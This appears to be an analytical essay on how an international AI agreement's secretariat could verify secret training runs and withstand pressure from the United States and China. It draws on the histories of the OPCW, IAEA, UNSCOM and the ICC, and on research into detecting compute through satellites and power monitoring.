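José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members had unanimously given him a second term, due to run until 2005, but in early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent the organisation's inspectors there and complicated the case for war.

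A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council that March. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget and had threatened to withhold its share, then called a special session of all the members. On April 22 they dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The 48 were well over two-thirds of the votes cast, but fewer than half of the governments taking part.

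Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful, because the head of an international organisation could not be independent if members could remove him at will. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages. By then the OPCW had a new head, and the Iraq war had begun.

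An AI agreement could better protect the head of its secretariat by allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct and requiring a tribunal to rule before the head leaves office. A single long term would also help, since a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please governments.

### Borrowed intelligence and borrowed staff

The IAEA has no spies, and it learns of most secret programmes from governments or other outsiders. According to Findlay, by 2015 its secretariat had detected only one major noncompliance case by itself, North Korea's. Its 2011 report on Syria relied partly on a photograph and satellite images from member states. Israel, which had bombed the suspected reactor, refused to provide the evidence for its suspicion. Egypt, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked why the agency had no satellite images of the site for the six weeks after the bombing. A report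 that relies on intelligence invites such questions, and the secretariat often cannot answer them because the images belong to someone else.

Governments can also use inspectors to gather intelligence for themselves. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, borrowed staff and equipment from member states. In early 1999, American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and it was partly right. The inspectors had left Iraq before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned.

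The Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its inspectors as UN staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. This is a good rule for an AI secretariat too. The secretariat should treat a tip from Washington about a Chinese data centre as a reason to investigate, and report only what its own staff have confirmed.

An AI secretariat would find it harder to recruit independent staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to developing the most advanced models. Most work for American or Chinese companies. The secretariat would therefore have to hire people who had recently worked for a company they might inspect, or for its main competitor, and the accused government would point this out.

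### The dispute over Douma

A report can also lose credibility when its authors disagree. On April 7, 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. In March 2019 the inspectors, who had no mandate to assign blame, reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

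Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked. Its author, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, thought the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which suggested that Syria's opponents had staged the attack. Another former inspector said that managers had removed doubts from an early draft. The Director-General replied that the two men had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. In 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have the power to name culprits, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had probably dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people.

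Russia took advantage of the dispute. It arranged for Henderson to address an informal meeting of the Security Council, and in October 2020 it proposed Bustani as a speaker, but other members blocked him. The 2023 report answered the staging theory in detail, but by then Russia had been citing the leaks for almost four years.

The OPCW might have lost less credibility by publishing Henderson's assessment with the original report, along with its reasons for rejecting it. Courts routinely publish dissents. A government could encourage loyal nationals on the staff to dissent whenever a report went against it, but readers could at least judge a published dissent on its evidence, and it wouldn't look like something the organisation wanted to hide, as a leaked one does.

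### Why the IAEA leaves the word "noncompliance" to the Board

The IAEA's secretariat has tried to protect itself by reporting facts and letting governments draw the legal conclusion. Hans Blix used the word "noncompliance" for Iraq, North Korea and Romania. The word became a problem only in 2003, when Board members disagreed about Iran. Blix's successor, ElBaradei, asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use it. They said he did not, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing as "noncompliance".

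The secretariat has since avoided the word "noncompliance." It reported "breaches" by Libya and "failures" by South Korea and Egypt. In Syria's case, it used none of these terms and described a probable reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board still found Libya and Syria in noncompliance.

Findlay supports the change. If the secretariat accused a state of noncompliance and the Board refused to agree, the secretariat's reputation would suffer. A state may also correct a problem more readily if nobody has yet condemned the state for it. Australia took the opposing view, telling the Board in 2003 that leaving out the word was itself a political choice. ElBaradei did have political reasons. He feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done, and his sympathisers say he wanted to give diplomacy more time after failing to prevent the war in Iraq. The Board then copied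 his milder wording in its November 2003 resolution.

Factual language can also draw criticism. In his report that month, ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme. He seems to have meant that there was no proof. The American governor accused the agency of dismissing important facts, and Findlay calls ElBaradei's sentence unnecessary.

People can also read too much into a finding. Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that noncompliance does not prove that a state has a secret weapons programme, although Israel reportedly timed its 2025 attack on Iran to follow the Board's finding. She also criticises Iran for blaming the Board's decision on the secretariat, whose job is technical.

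An AI secretariat should probably copy the IAEA's division of labour, because a technical body that declares the United States noncompliant and then loses the vote would struggle to regain its credibility. But the secretariat should still say plainly how likely it thinks a forbidden training run was, and whether "no evidence" means that inspectors looked and found nothing or that the government kept them out.

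### What inspectors could learn about the secret training run

In the hypothetical secret training run, the suspicion rests on satellite images and an engineer's account. The government offers a tour but withholds the logs. Inspectors might obtain the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it could establish | How the government might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The site is larger than declared | The extra cooling is for future expansion |
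| A visit and a chip count | How many chips are there now | They arrived after the date in question |
| Power records | The site ran in a pattern typical of training | Another workload has the same pattern |
| Computer logs and network records | What the chips were doing, if the records are complete | The records contain military secrets |
| The engineer's account | Who ordered the run, when and why | The engineer is lying for money or asylum |

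Satellites would work well here because the site in the example is so large, with 100,000 H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller data centres. A more patient government could use 10,000 chips and still cross the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months.

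Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely find more. But the 100,000 chips in the example are only 0.5% of the total.

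Power meters could show whether a known site is training AI. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

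They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The best one, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this method also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

These figures come from simulated data centres, and even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when many sites are monitored. Suppose meters monitor 500 data centres for a year and one of them conducts a disguised five-week run. At these rates, the secretariat would get about 30 true alarms and 180 false ones, so a single alarm would have only a one-in-seven chance of being real. Thirty alarms at one site in five weeks could hardly be a coincidence, but they could still come from a lawful workload with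 a similar rhythm, which would set off the meter repeatedly. The alarms would therefore justify an inspection but would not be enough to support a finding of noncompliance.

Measurements closer to the chips are more precise. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some in which training was hidden within work declared as serving customers. To take such readings, inspectors would have to attach equipment inside the data centre, where the owner has more secrets to protect.

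Inspectors could also record the data passing in and out of a cluster of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would do this without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. The device would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but it would not help find an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network taps among six layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat several systems at once.

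Nearly all these tools have to be in place before the run begins. Inspectors can already visit data centres, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet reliably check rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. If the agreement in the example came into force before then, the secretariat would depend heavily on the engineer.

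In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying largely on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The engineer in the AI example might be telling the truth, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a tool for checking developers' claims. But Harack and colleagues expect checks on people to provide less certainty than checks on hardware. The secretariat should look for details in the engineer's account that only a participant could know, such as the dates of equipment failures, and compare them with electricity or repair records.

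### How much proof should a board require?

International bodies use different standards of proof. The OPCW's investigators look for "reasonable grounds", while the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The IAEA Board accepted a finding of "very likely" in the case of Syria's reactor. Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept.

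A low standard of proof would make it easier to find the United States or China in breach, but mistaken findings would do harm. If a board wrongly found that China had conducted a forbidden run, the United States might start one of its own in response. A very high standard would benefit the government that hid its records best.

In 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters had done to two British warships. Britain could not search Albania for proof, so the court let it rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as that evidence left no reasonable doubt. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. An AI board could likewise draw conclusions from missing logs, although a government may have honest reasons for protecting military data.

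The best solution is to write the agreement so that the board rarely has to prove the run itself. The agreement could require owners to declare their chips, keep logs for several years and let inspectors check them under agreed protections. Failing to do any one of these would be a breach. In the example, a chip count could prove the false declaration almost beyond dispute, and the refusal to hand over the logs would need no further proof. Syria's case worked in much the same way, since the Board found that Syria had failed to declare a reactor, not that it was building a bomb.

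Before finding that the run took place, the board could require the secretariat to conclude that it was "very likely", based on at least two kinds of evidence from independent sources. The satellite images and the engineer's story would probably not meet that standard, because the images show only that the site could have conducted the run. Five weeks of suspicious power readings that matched the engineer's dates would probably be enough. To order an inspection, the board should need only a reasonable suspicion, which the images alone would provide.

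### The draft's technical body

The superintelligence agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted relies on a Coalition Technical Body for its facts. Under Article III.4, the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, appoints the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. If recall counts as a proactive decision, it needs the consent of both countries. The Director-General would then be safer than Bustani was, because an accused government could not dismiss them without its rival's consent. But either government could refuse to renew the appointment, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would have to avoid offending either one.

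Under Article III.5, the Council's members also provide the body's entire regular budget. At first, the body would have only two contributors, both of which it might have to accuse.

The secretariat's staff would depend on the American and Chinese governments for much of their evidence. Officials from both countries would interview AI researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present, and each country could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues argue that no international body has ever had an intelligence service good enough to reassure the great powers. Relying on the two governments is realistic, but third countries would then mostly be reading a summary of what the two rivals had chosen to share.

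Article X.4 gives Washington and Beijing everything the body learns, so neither government could accuse the staff of hiding or distorting evidence that both had seen. But it would also openly link inspections to intelligence gathering, and that link discredited UNSCOM. Companies in other countries would have good reason to fear that their secrets would reach American and Chinese competitors.

Article X.4 also conflicts with the draft's protection for whistleblowers. Article X.2 requires the technical body to protect their identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer reported a secret run in China, Article X.4 would require the body to pass the whole report to Beijing. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and an exception for whistleblowers would fix it. Without one, a well-advised engineer would go to a foreign government instead, and China could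 then dismiss the evidence as enemy intelligence.

### Joint teams and independent panels

The rivals could also inspect together. Brazil and Argentina, which both had secret nuclear programmes until around 1990, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A joint American and Chinese team could install the meters, count the chips and sign each set of readings the day they were taken. The accused government would then find it hard to claim that someone had invented the data.

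A joint team is less suited to interpreting the data, since its two halves would probably disagree whenever the answer mattered. China might also struggle to staff its half. Asia Society notes that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI but that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

An independent panel could make that judgement. Its members would come from other countries and serve fixed terms, and the agreement would have to provide their mandate and budget from the start so that a major power couldn't veto their renewal. The Security Council, with Russia's support, had set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In 2017, Russia vetoed the team's renewal when the team was about to report on a sarin attack, and again after it blamed the Syrian government. OPCW members then voted to let their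 own secretariat name culprits, which led to the 2023 report on Douma.

Technology could reduce how much anyone has to trust the panel. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, with hardware that both sides have inspected. The accused government would send its encrypted records there, and agreed software would check them against the rules. Both sides would learn the result without seeing each other's secrets. This would help a government that wanted to prove its innocence, but it would not settle a dispute over a site that the government denied having.

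There is some interest in this approach in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discusses methods based on oversight, technical proof and the infrastructure itself, and cautions that some are more mature than others. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold safety records, because cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's contents.

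The two designs would work best together, with joint teams collecting the evidence and an independent panel judging it and publishing any dissents. In the secret-run case, the panel might report that the site had 60,000 undeclared chips, that the power readings matched training on 31 of 35 days, and that it considered a forbidden run very likely. The accused government would probably still reject the conclusion. But if its own inspectors had signed the chip count and the power readings, it would have to offer another explanation for them, and other governments could judge whether that explanation was plausible.

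## How do great powers retaliate against international bodies?

A government that can't explain away the evidence against it can still punish the body that gathered it. Between them, the United States, Russia and China have retaliated by freezing officials' assets, trying judges in their absence, withholding funding and withdrawing from membership. But governments also leave international bodies because they dislike them in general, and those departures are weak evidence of how they would react to a finding of noncompliance.

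### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, but the court has jurisdiction over crimes committed by anyone on the territory of its 125 members, as van den Berg explained in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). Afghanistan and Palestine joined, which brought American soldiers and Israeli leaders under its jurisdiction.

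In March 2020 the court's appeals judges allowed its prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, to investigate crimes in Afghanistan by the Taliban, Afghan forces, and American troops and intelligence officers. That September the first Trump administration froze the American assets of Bensouda and one of her senior staff. While still under sanctions, she opened another investigation in March 2021, into crimes in the Palestinian territories. President Biden lifted the sanctions a month later.

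Trump resumed sanctions against the court in February 2025, less than three months after it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. The Senate had just blocked a bill requiring sanctions, so Trump used emergency powers in *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025). By August 2026, his administration had sanctioned 13 people. It sanctioned Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, four judges in June, four more officials in August and two more judges in December. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026).

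Washington imposed most of these sanctions in response to particular acts. It tied three of the four officials in the August 2025 group to the Israeli warrants and one to the Afghan investigation, according to JURIST's *US imposes new round of sanctions on ICC officials*. On December 15, 2025, the court ruled against Israel in an appeal. Three days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two of the judges, and his statement, *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (2025), cited their votes. The next judge to hear such a case would know that a vote could lead to sanctions.

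The sanctions freeze an official's assets in the United States and largely cut the official off from the American financial system, DW reported. They also restrict officials in Europe, because banks and companies there use American services or fear American fines. Khan lost his Microsoft email account in 2025, although Microsoft denied cutting off the court. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a room in France within hours.

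On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the whole court. The sanctions froze all the court's property in the United States or in American hands, subject to some licences and exceptions, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions. American companies got six months to end their business with the court. After that, the court will lose access to dollars and to American financial services and technology, as Quell reported in *'Piece by piece'* (2026). The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), issued separate licences covering some telecommunications and office software, pension payments and certain detainees.

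The main deadline is April 7, 2027. IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the delay is meant to leave room for a diplomatic settlement. But in July Rubio had promised to take the court apart "brick by brick". JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) notes that only the court's members can dissolve it. The State Department was therefore also considering urging members, through diplomacy, to leave, according to the Zoryan Institute.

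### Has the court softened?

On November 12, 2026, five weeks after the United States sanctioned the court, its judges closed the part of the Afghan investigation that could have reached Americans. Earlier events suggest that this was not the surrender it looks like. Khan had set aside the inquiries into Americans in September 2021, citing problems with evidence, as Ziegler recounts in *ICC judges close Afghanistan investigation covering alleged US war crimes* (2026). Biden had already lifted the first sanctions by then, and the second round was more than three years away.

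The judges said prosecutors had not shown that they could investigate effectively in Afghanistan beyond the Taliban case, according to The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026). They also closed an inquiry into a local branch of Islamic State, a group the United States had no wish to protect. However, the judges cited "significant limitations" on gathering evidence without explaining them, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026), and American pressure may have been among them. Prosecutors have appealed.

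An earlier decision is harder to defend. In April 2019, a week after the United States revoked Bensouda's visa, other judges refused to let her open the Afghan investigation. They said it had little chance of success because governments would not cooperate. The refusal may have been a concession to the United States, but appeals judges overturned it in 2020.

The court's member governments have been firm in public. The United States wants them to limit the court's powers to citizens of member states, but they adopted none of the American demands at their annual meeting. On December 7, 2026, they unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 governments to seek an end to the sanctions. The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reported that the group cannot make decisions for the other members.

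Some diplomats were more flexible in private. Several told van den Berg that members could clarify whether the court may prosecute the sitting leaders of countries that never joined. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had all called for the court to exclude sitting heads of state. Xi did so even though China faces no warrant. Similarly, if an AI secretariat accused one of the two leading powers, the other might object to the precedent more than it welcomed the accusation.

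### Russian trials and Chinese travel bans

Russia retaliated against the ICC after the court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the removal of children from occupied Ukraine. Within days, Russian investigators opened criminal cases against Khan and three judges. In December 2025, a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced them to between three and a half and 15 years in prison. Russia also made it a crime to help the court.

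These measures limit where the officials can safely travel, but they don't close bank accounts in The Hague. The court responded in 2024 by issuing warrants for four more senior Russians, including Sergei Shoigu, who had been defence minister until that May, and Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces.

China has retaliated against the European Union by sanctioning some of its bodies. On March 22, 2021, the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one organisation over abuses in Xinjiang. The same day, China sanctioned ten Europeans, five of them members of the European Parliament. It also sanctioned two EU bodies (the Parliament's human rights subcommittee and a committee of ambassadors that handles foreign policy) and two research and advocacy organisations. China barred the ten people from entering the country, and barred both them and the organisations from doing business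 with it.

China's sanctions backfired. China and the EU had just finished negotiating an investment agreement after seven years, and it needed the European Parliament's approval. In May 2021 the Parliament voted 599 to 30 not to consider the agreement while the sanctions lasted. China lifted its sanctions on the Parliament's members and its subcommittee in April 2025 without getting the EU to lift its own, and the agreement remains unratified.

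### Withholding money

In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. American laws from 1990 and 1994 forbid the government to fund any UN agency that does so, and President Obama had no power to waive them. The United States immediately stopped paying its share of UNESCO's budget, which was 22%, or around $80 million a year.

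UNESCO froze hiring, cut programmes and raised donations from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and others, but it didn't reconsider Palestine's membership. The United States lost its vote there in 2013 for not paying, gave formal notice of leaving in 2017, and rejoined in 2023, owing $619 million, after Congress allowed a waiver. The punishment therefore failed at UNESCO. But it probably discouraged Palestinian applications to other agencies, because it showed that the United States would enforce the law. Automatic retaliation seems to be better at deterring decisions than at reversing them.

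The United States has owed the UN money for decades, partly because Congress caps what the country will pay for peacekeeping, partly because of disputes over particular programmes, and partly because it usually pays late in the year. American pressure over the debt has won concessions, however. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of it if the UN made reforms and charged the United States less. The next year the General Assembly cut the maximum share of the regular budget that any one country can be charged from 25% to 22%, and the businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the difference for a year.

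In early 2026 the United States owed the United Nations about $2.2 billion in regular dues, roughly a third of it for the current year. A country that owes two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can't make it pay. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith notes in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the United States also has no right to choose which parts of the regular budget its dues support.

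China owes 20% of the UN's regular budget and eventually pays in full, but often late. In 2024 its money arrived in the last week of December. By then the UN had frozen hiring and dropped work because it was short of cash. The UN's financial rules then require it to credit unspent money to the members, which reduces what they pay later. A late payment can do much of the damage of a missing one without the payer losing its vote. No public evidence ties China's timing to a particular UN decision. China has been more direct in the General Assembly's budget committee, where it and Russia have repeatedly tried to remove funds for human rights investigations.

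The United States also pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. It hasn't used this funding to influence a finding of noncompliance, perhaps because it has supported every such finding. If an AI body depended as heavily on American money and then accused the United States, that would be the first real test of whether the country would use its funding this way.

### The American walkout from the IAEA

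The IAEA once lost American support over a vote that was not about safeguards. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In September 1982, Arab states and their supporters persuaded the agency's General Conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials by 41 votes to 39, which kept Israel out of the meeting. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and payments while it reconsidered its membership.

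The United States returned in February 1983, after the agency assured it that Israel remained a member with full rights. No later conference has rejected Israel's credentials. This is about the clearest case of successful retaliation on record, and it took five months. The agency lost little by giving way, because the credentials covered a single meeting that had already ended and the vote had been close. It would have lost far more by withdrawing a finding based on inspectors' evidence.

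### Other American departures

The United States is due to leave UNESCO for the third time on December 31, 2026. The government complained of "divisive" cultural causes and of Palestine's membership, so this departure reflects both general dislike and an old grievance. It left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, mainly because of the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and what Trump considered unfair American dues. The WHO had not ruled against the United States. The country quit the Human Rights Council in 2018, citing the Council's treatment of Israel and its admission of abusive governments. Trump withdrew again in February 2025, and that November the United States did not attend the Council's regular review of the US human rights record.

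On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the UN's climate convention, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a group of European road laboratories. Galbraith points out that most of the 66 are informal groups or offices inside the UN rather than organisations or treaties. The government gave no specific reasons for leaving any of them, but described them collectively as wasteful, badly run or a threat to sovereignty.

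Hardly any of the 66 bodies in January's order could have ruled that the United States had broken an obligation. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation comes as close as any, because it can publish factual reports on whether the United States, Canada and Mexico enforce their environmental laws. The order does not include the IAEA, the OPCW, ICAO or the WTO, which can all judge the United States in some way. The order therefore does not amount to 66 acts of retaliation. But a government that leaves so many bodies for general reasons wouldn't need much provocation to leave one that had just accused it of noncompliance.

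### Russia and the Council of Europe

Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996 and so accepted the authority of the European Court of Human Rights. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia boycotted the assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its dues of about €33 million a year, around 7% of the Council's budget.

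In June 2019 the assembly changed its rules so that it could no longer take away a delegation's vote when members challenged the delegation's credentials. It then let the Russians back in, and Russia started paying again, although it still held Crimea and had met none of the assembly's demands. Ukraine's delegation left in protest. Supporters of the deal argued that Russian citizens would otherwise lose access to the court. This was a serious reason, since thousands of Russians complained to the court every year. But the rule change also removed one of the Council's few penalties, which benefited Russia, the state the Council had tried to penalise.

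The arrangement lasted 32 months. The Council suspended Russia the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. On March 15 Russia announced it was leaving, and the next day the other members expelled it. This time the remaining members covered the missing dues. The court kept jurisdiction over Russian acts up to September 2022, and in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down Flight MH17. Russia had already passed a law to ignore the court's rulings.

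### Pressure before publication

A government can avoid the need to retaliate by blocking a report before it is published. China tried this with the UN human rights office's report on Xinjiang. In December 2021 the office said it hoped to publish within weeks. Michelle Bachelet, the UN's human rights chief, then spent months negotiating a visit to China, which she made in May 2022. That summer Chinese diplomats circulated a letter asking her not to publish. She later said that around 40 governments had signed such a letter and that she was under "tremendous pressure" from both sides.

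Bachelet published the report on August 31, 2022, minutes before her term ended. China had received the text in advance, and the office released China's long rebuttal alongside it. China's ambassador in Geneva said that the office had closed the door to cooperation.

China's pressure probably delayed the report by several months, and a delay like that helps the accused state when a body wants to act on fresh evidence. The pressure didn't remove the report's most damaging conclusion, about crimes against humanity. Outsiders can't tell how much else the office cut or softened, because nobody has published the earlier drafts. Bachelet was leaving her post, so China had little left to threaten her with.

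### When did retaliation work?

The cases below leave out the January 2026 order and the exit from the WHO because neither followed a specific decision that an international body could have reversed. They include American pressure on the UN over its dues, which also had no single cause, because it came with specific demands.

| Body and date | What the government did | What provoked it | Did the body give way? |
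|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1982–83 | US suspended participation and payment | Rejection of Israel's credentials | Yes |
| UN, 1990s | US withheld dues | Several disputes | Yes, by lowering the American share |
| UNESCO, from 2011 | US stopped paying | Admission of Palestine | No |
| Council of Europe, 2017–19 | Russia stopped paying | Loss of its vote | Yes |
| EU bodies, 2021 | China imposed sanctions | EU sanctions over Xinjiang | No |
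| UN human rights office, 2022 | China lobbied against a report | The draft | It published late |
| ICC, from 2023 | Russia prosecuted officials | Warrant for Putin | No |
| ICC, from 2025 | US sanctioned officials, then the court | Israeli and Afghan cases | Not clearly |

How a government can retaliate against an international body depends largely on whether it is a member. The United States, Russia and China used sanctions or criminal charges mainly against bodies they had not joined. One exception is the 2025 US sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, over her support for the ICC's Israeli cases. Where the three governments were members, they could withhold money or leave, and threats to do so produced all three clear concessions.

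All three concessions also concerned money, seats or votes, which governments are used to trading, and none reversed a factual finding. Judges and investigators seem less likely to yield to pressure, partly because they can't openly bargain over a judgment without destroying its value. But the record may understate how often they yield, because a prosecutor who drops a case early for fear of sanctions will usually give another reason.

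An AI board's finding against the United States or China would be a factual judgment by a group of governments. The experience of the IAEA and the Council of Europe suggests that the board might let the finding stand but might well trade away its consequences, for example by restoring a suspended vote in return for payment of overdue contributions. Governments have retaliated in other ways too. The United States, for example, acted from inside the WTO to block appointments to its Appellate Body, and from inside the OPCW to force out its head.

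### Which protections helped?

Other donors have been the most reliable protection against a loss of money. The Council of Europe replaced Russia's dues, and by 2025 the United States supplied only about 8% of UNESCO's funds, so the next US departure will hurt UNESCO much less than the 2011 cut did. The WHO still had to cut its two-year budget by about a fifth, even though its other members agreed to raise their dues by 20%.

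A reserve can cover the gap while the body finds or persuades donors. Suppose an AI body took a quarter of its income from the United States and a fifth from China. To survive two years without either, it would need savings of 90% of one year's budget. The UN's reserves are far smaller relative to its budget and have run out repeatedly. Members also tend to resent large reserves, so drafters should write the amount into the agreement and collect it in the first few years, before the body has accused any member of noncompliance.

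Savings don't help an international body much if banks refuse to transfer them. The ICC paid its staff months in advance in 2025, and it has begun to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026) covers this move away from American technology. In it, the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests that Washington may see the court as "an institutional pilot". If he is right, other bodies should make the same preparations before they need them.

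The European Union could help the court with its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies from obeying listed American sanctions. The statute would give a Dutch bank a legal reason to keep the court's account open. The Dutch foreign minister has called using it the "nuclear option", according to Quell. In *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), Reboul urged the European Commission to activate it before the American licence expires. But when the EU applied the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing the American market more than a European fine. A bank might treat a court in its own country differently, especially with several governments pressing it to, but nobody has tested this.

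In the Netherlands and other member states, immunity protects the ICC's officials from arrest and lawsuits over their official work. It doesn't bind the US Treasury or a court in Moscow, because neither the United States nor Russia accepted it.

American courts have offered limited help. In 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from punishing two American human rights advocates for working with the ICC, ruling that this probably violated their freedom of speech. Rights groups brought a similar case in July 2026, as Hurowitz reported in *Trump's Sanctions Against the ICC Are Unconstitutional, Rights Groups Say*. Three ICC judges are also suing to overturn their sanctions and the order that authorized them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A victory for the judges would matter much more than the Maine ruling, which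 protects only Americans who want to help the ICC.

Sanctions could hurt an AI inspectorate even more than they hurt the ICC. Many of the companies it had to inspect would be American, and American sanctions generally forbid US companies to provide services to anyone under sanctions. The owner of a data centre could then claim that cooperating with the inspectors would break the law. The ICC has had less of this problem because most of its witnesses and evidence are outside the United States.

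The agreement could require each member to pass a law, in force before the first inspection, that exempts the secretariat and its staff from national sanctions. A US president who wanted to punish the inspectors would then have to persuade Congress to repeal that law, instead of signing an order under emergency powers. China's leaders face no comparable check, so a Chinese exemption would offer less protection. The secretariat should also keep its accounts and records in more than one country, none of which it might have to accuse.

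## Would a finding drive the United States or China out of an AI agreement?

An international body can survive sanctions and unpaid dues, but an AI agreement probably couldn't survive if the United States or China left. Each would accept limits mainly to get the other to accept them, so if one left, the other would have little reason to stay. A threat to leave would therefore be the strongest response either could make to a finding, and the board would have to judge how seriously to take it.

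### How often states leave

Governments threaten to leave international organisations far more often than they leave, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026). They looked for departures in a century of news reports and in organisations' archives, counting only bodies that are based on a treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Across 534 such bodies they found 488 exits since 1914, about four-fifths of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 average three or four a year, and the rate has not risen recently.

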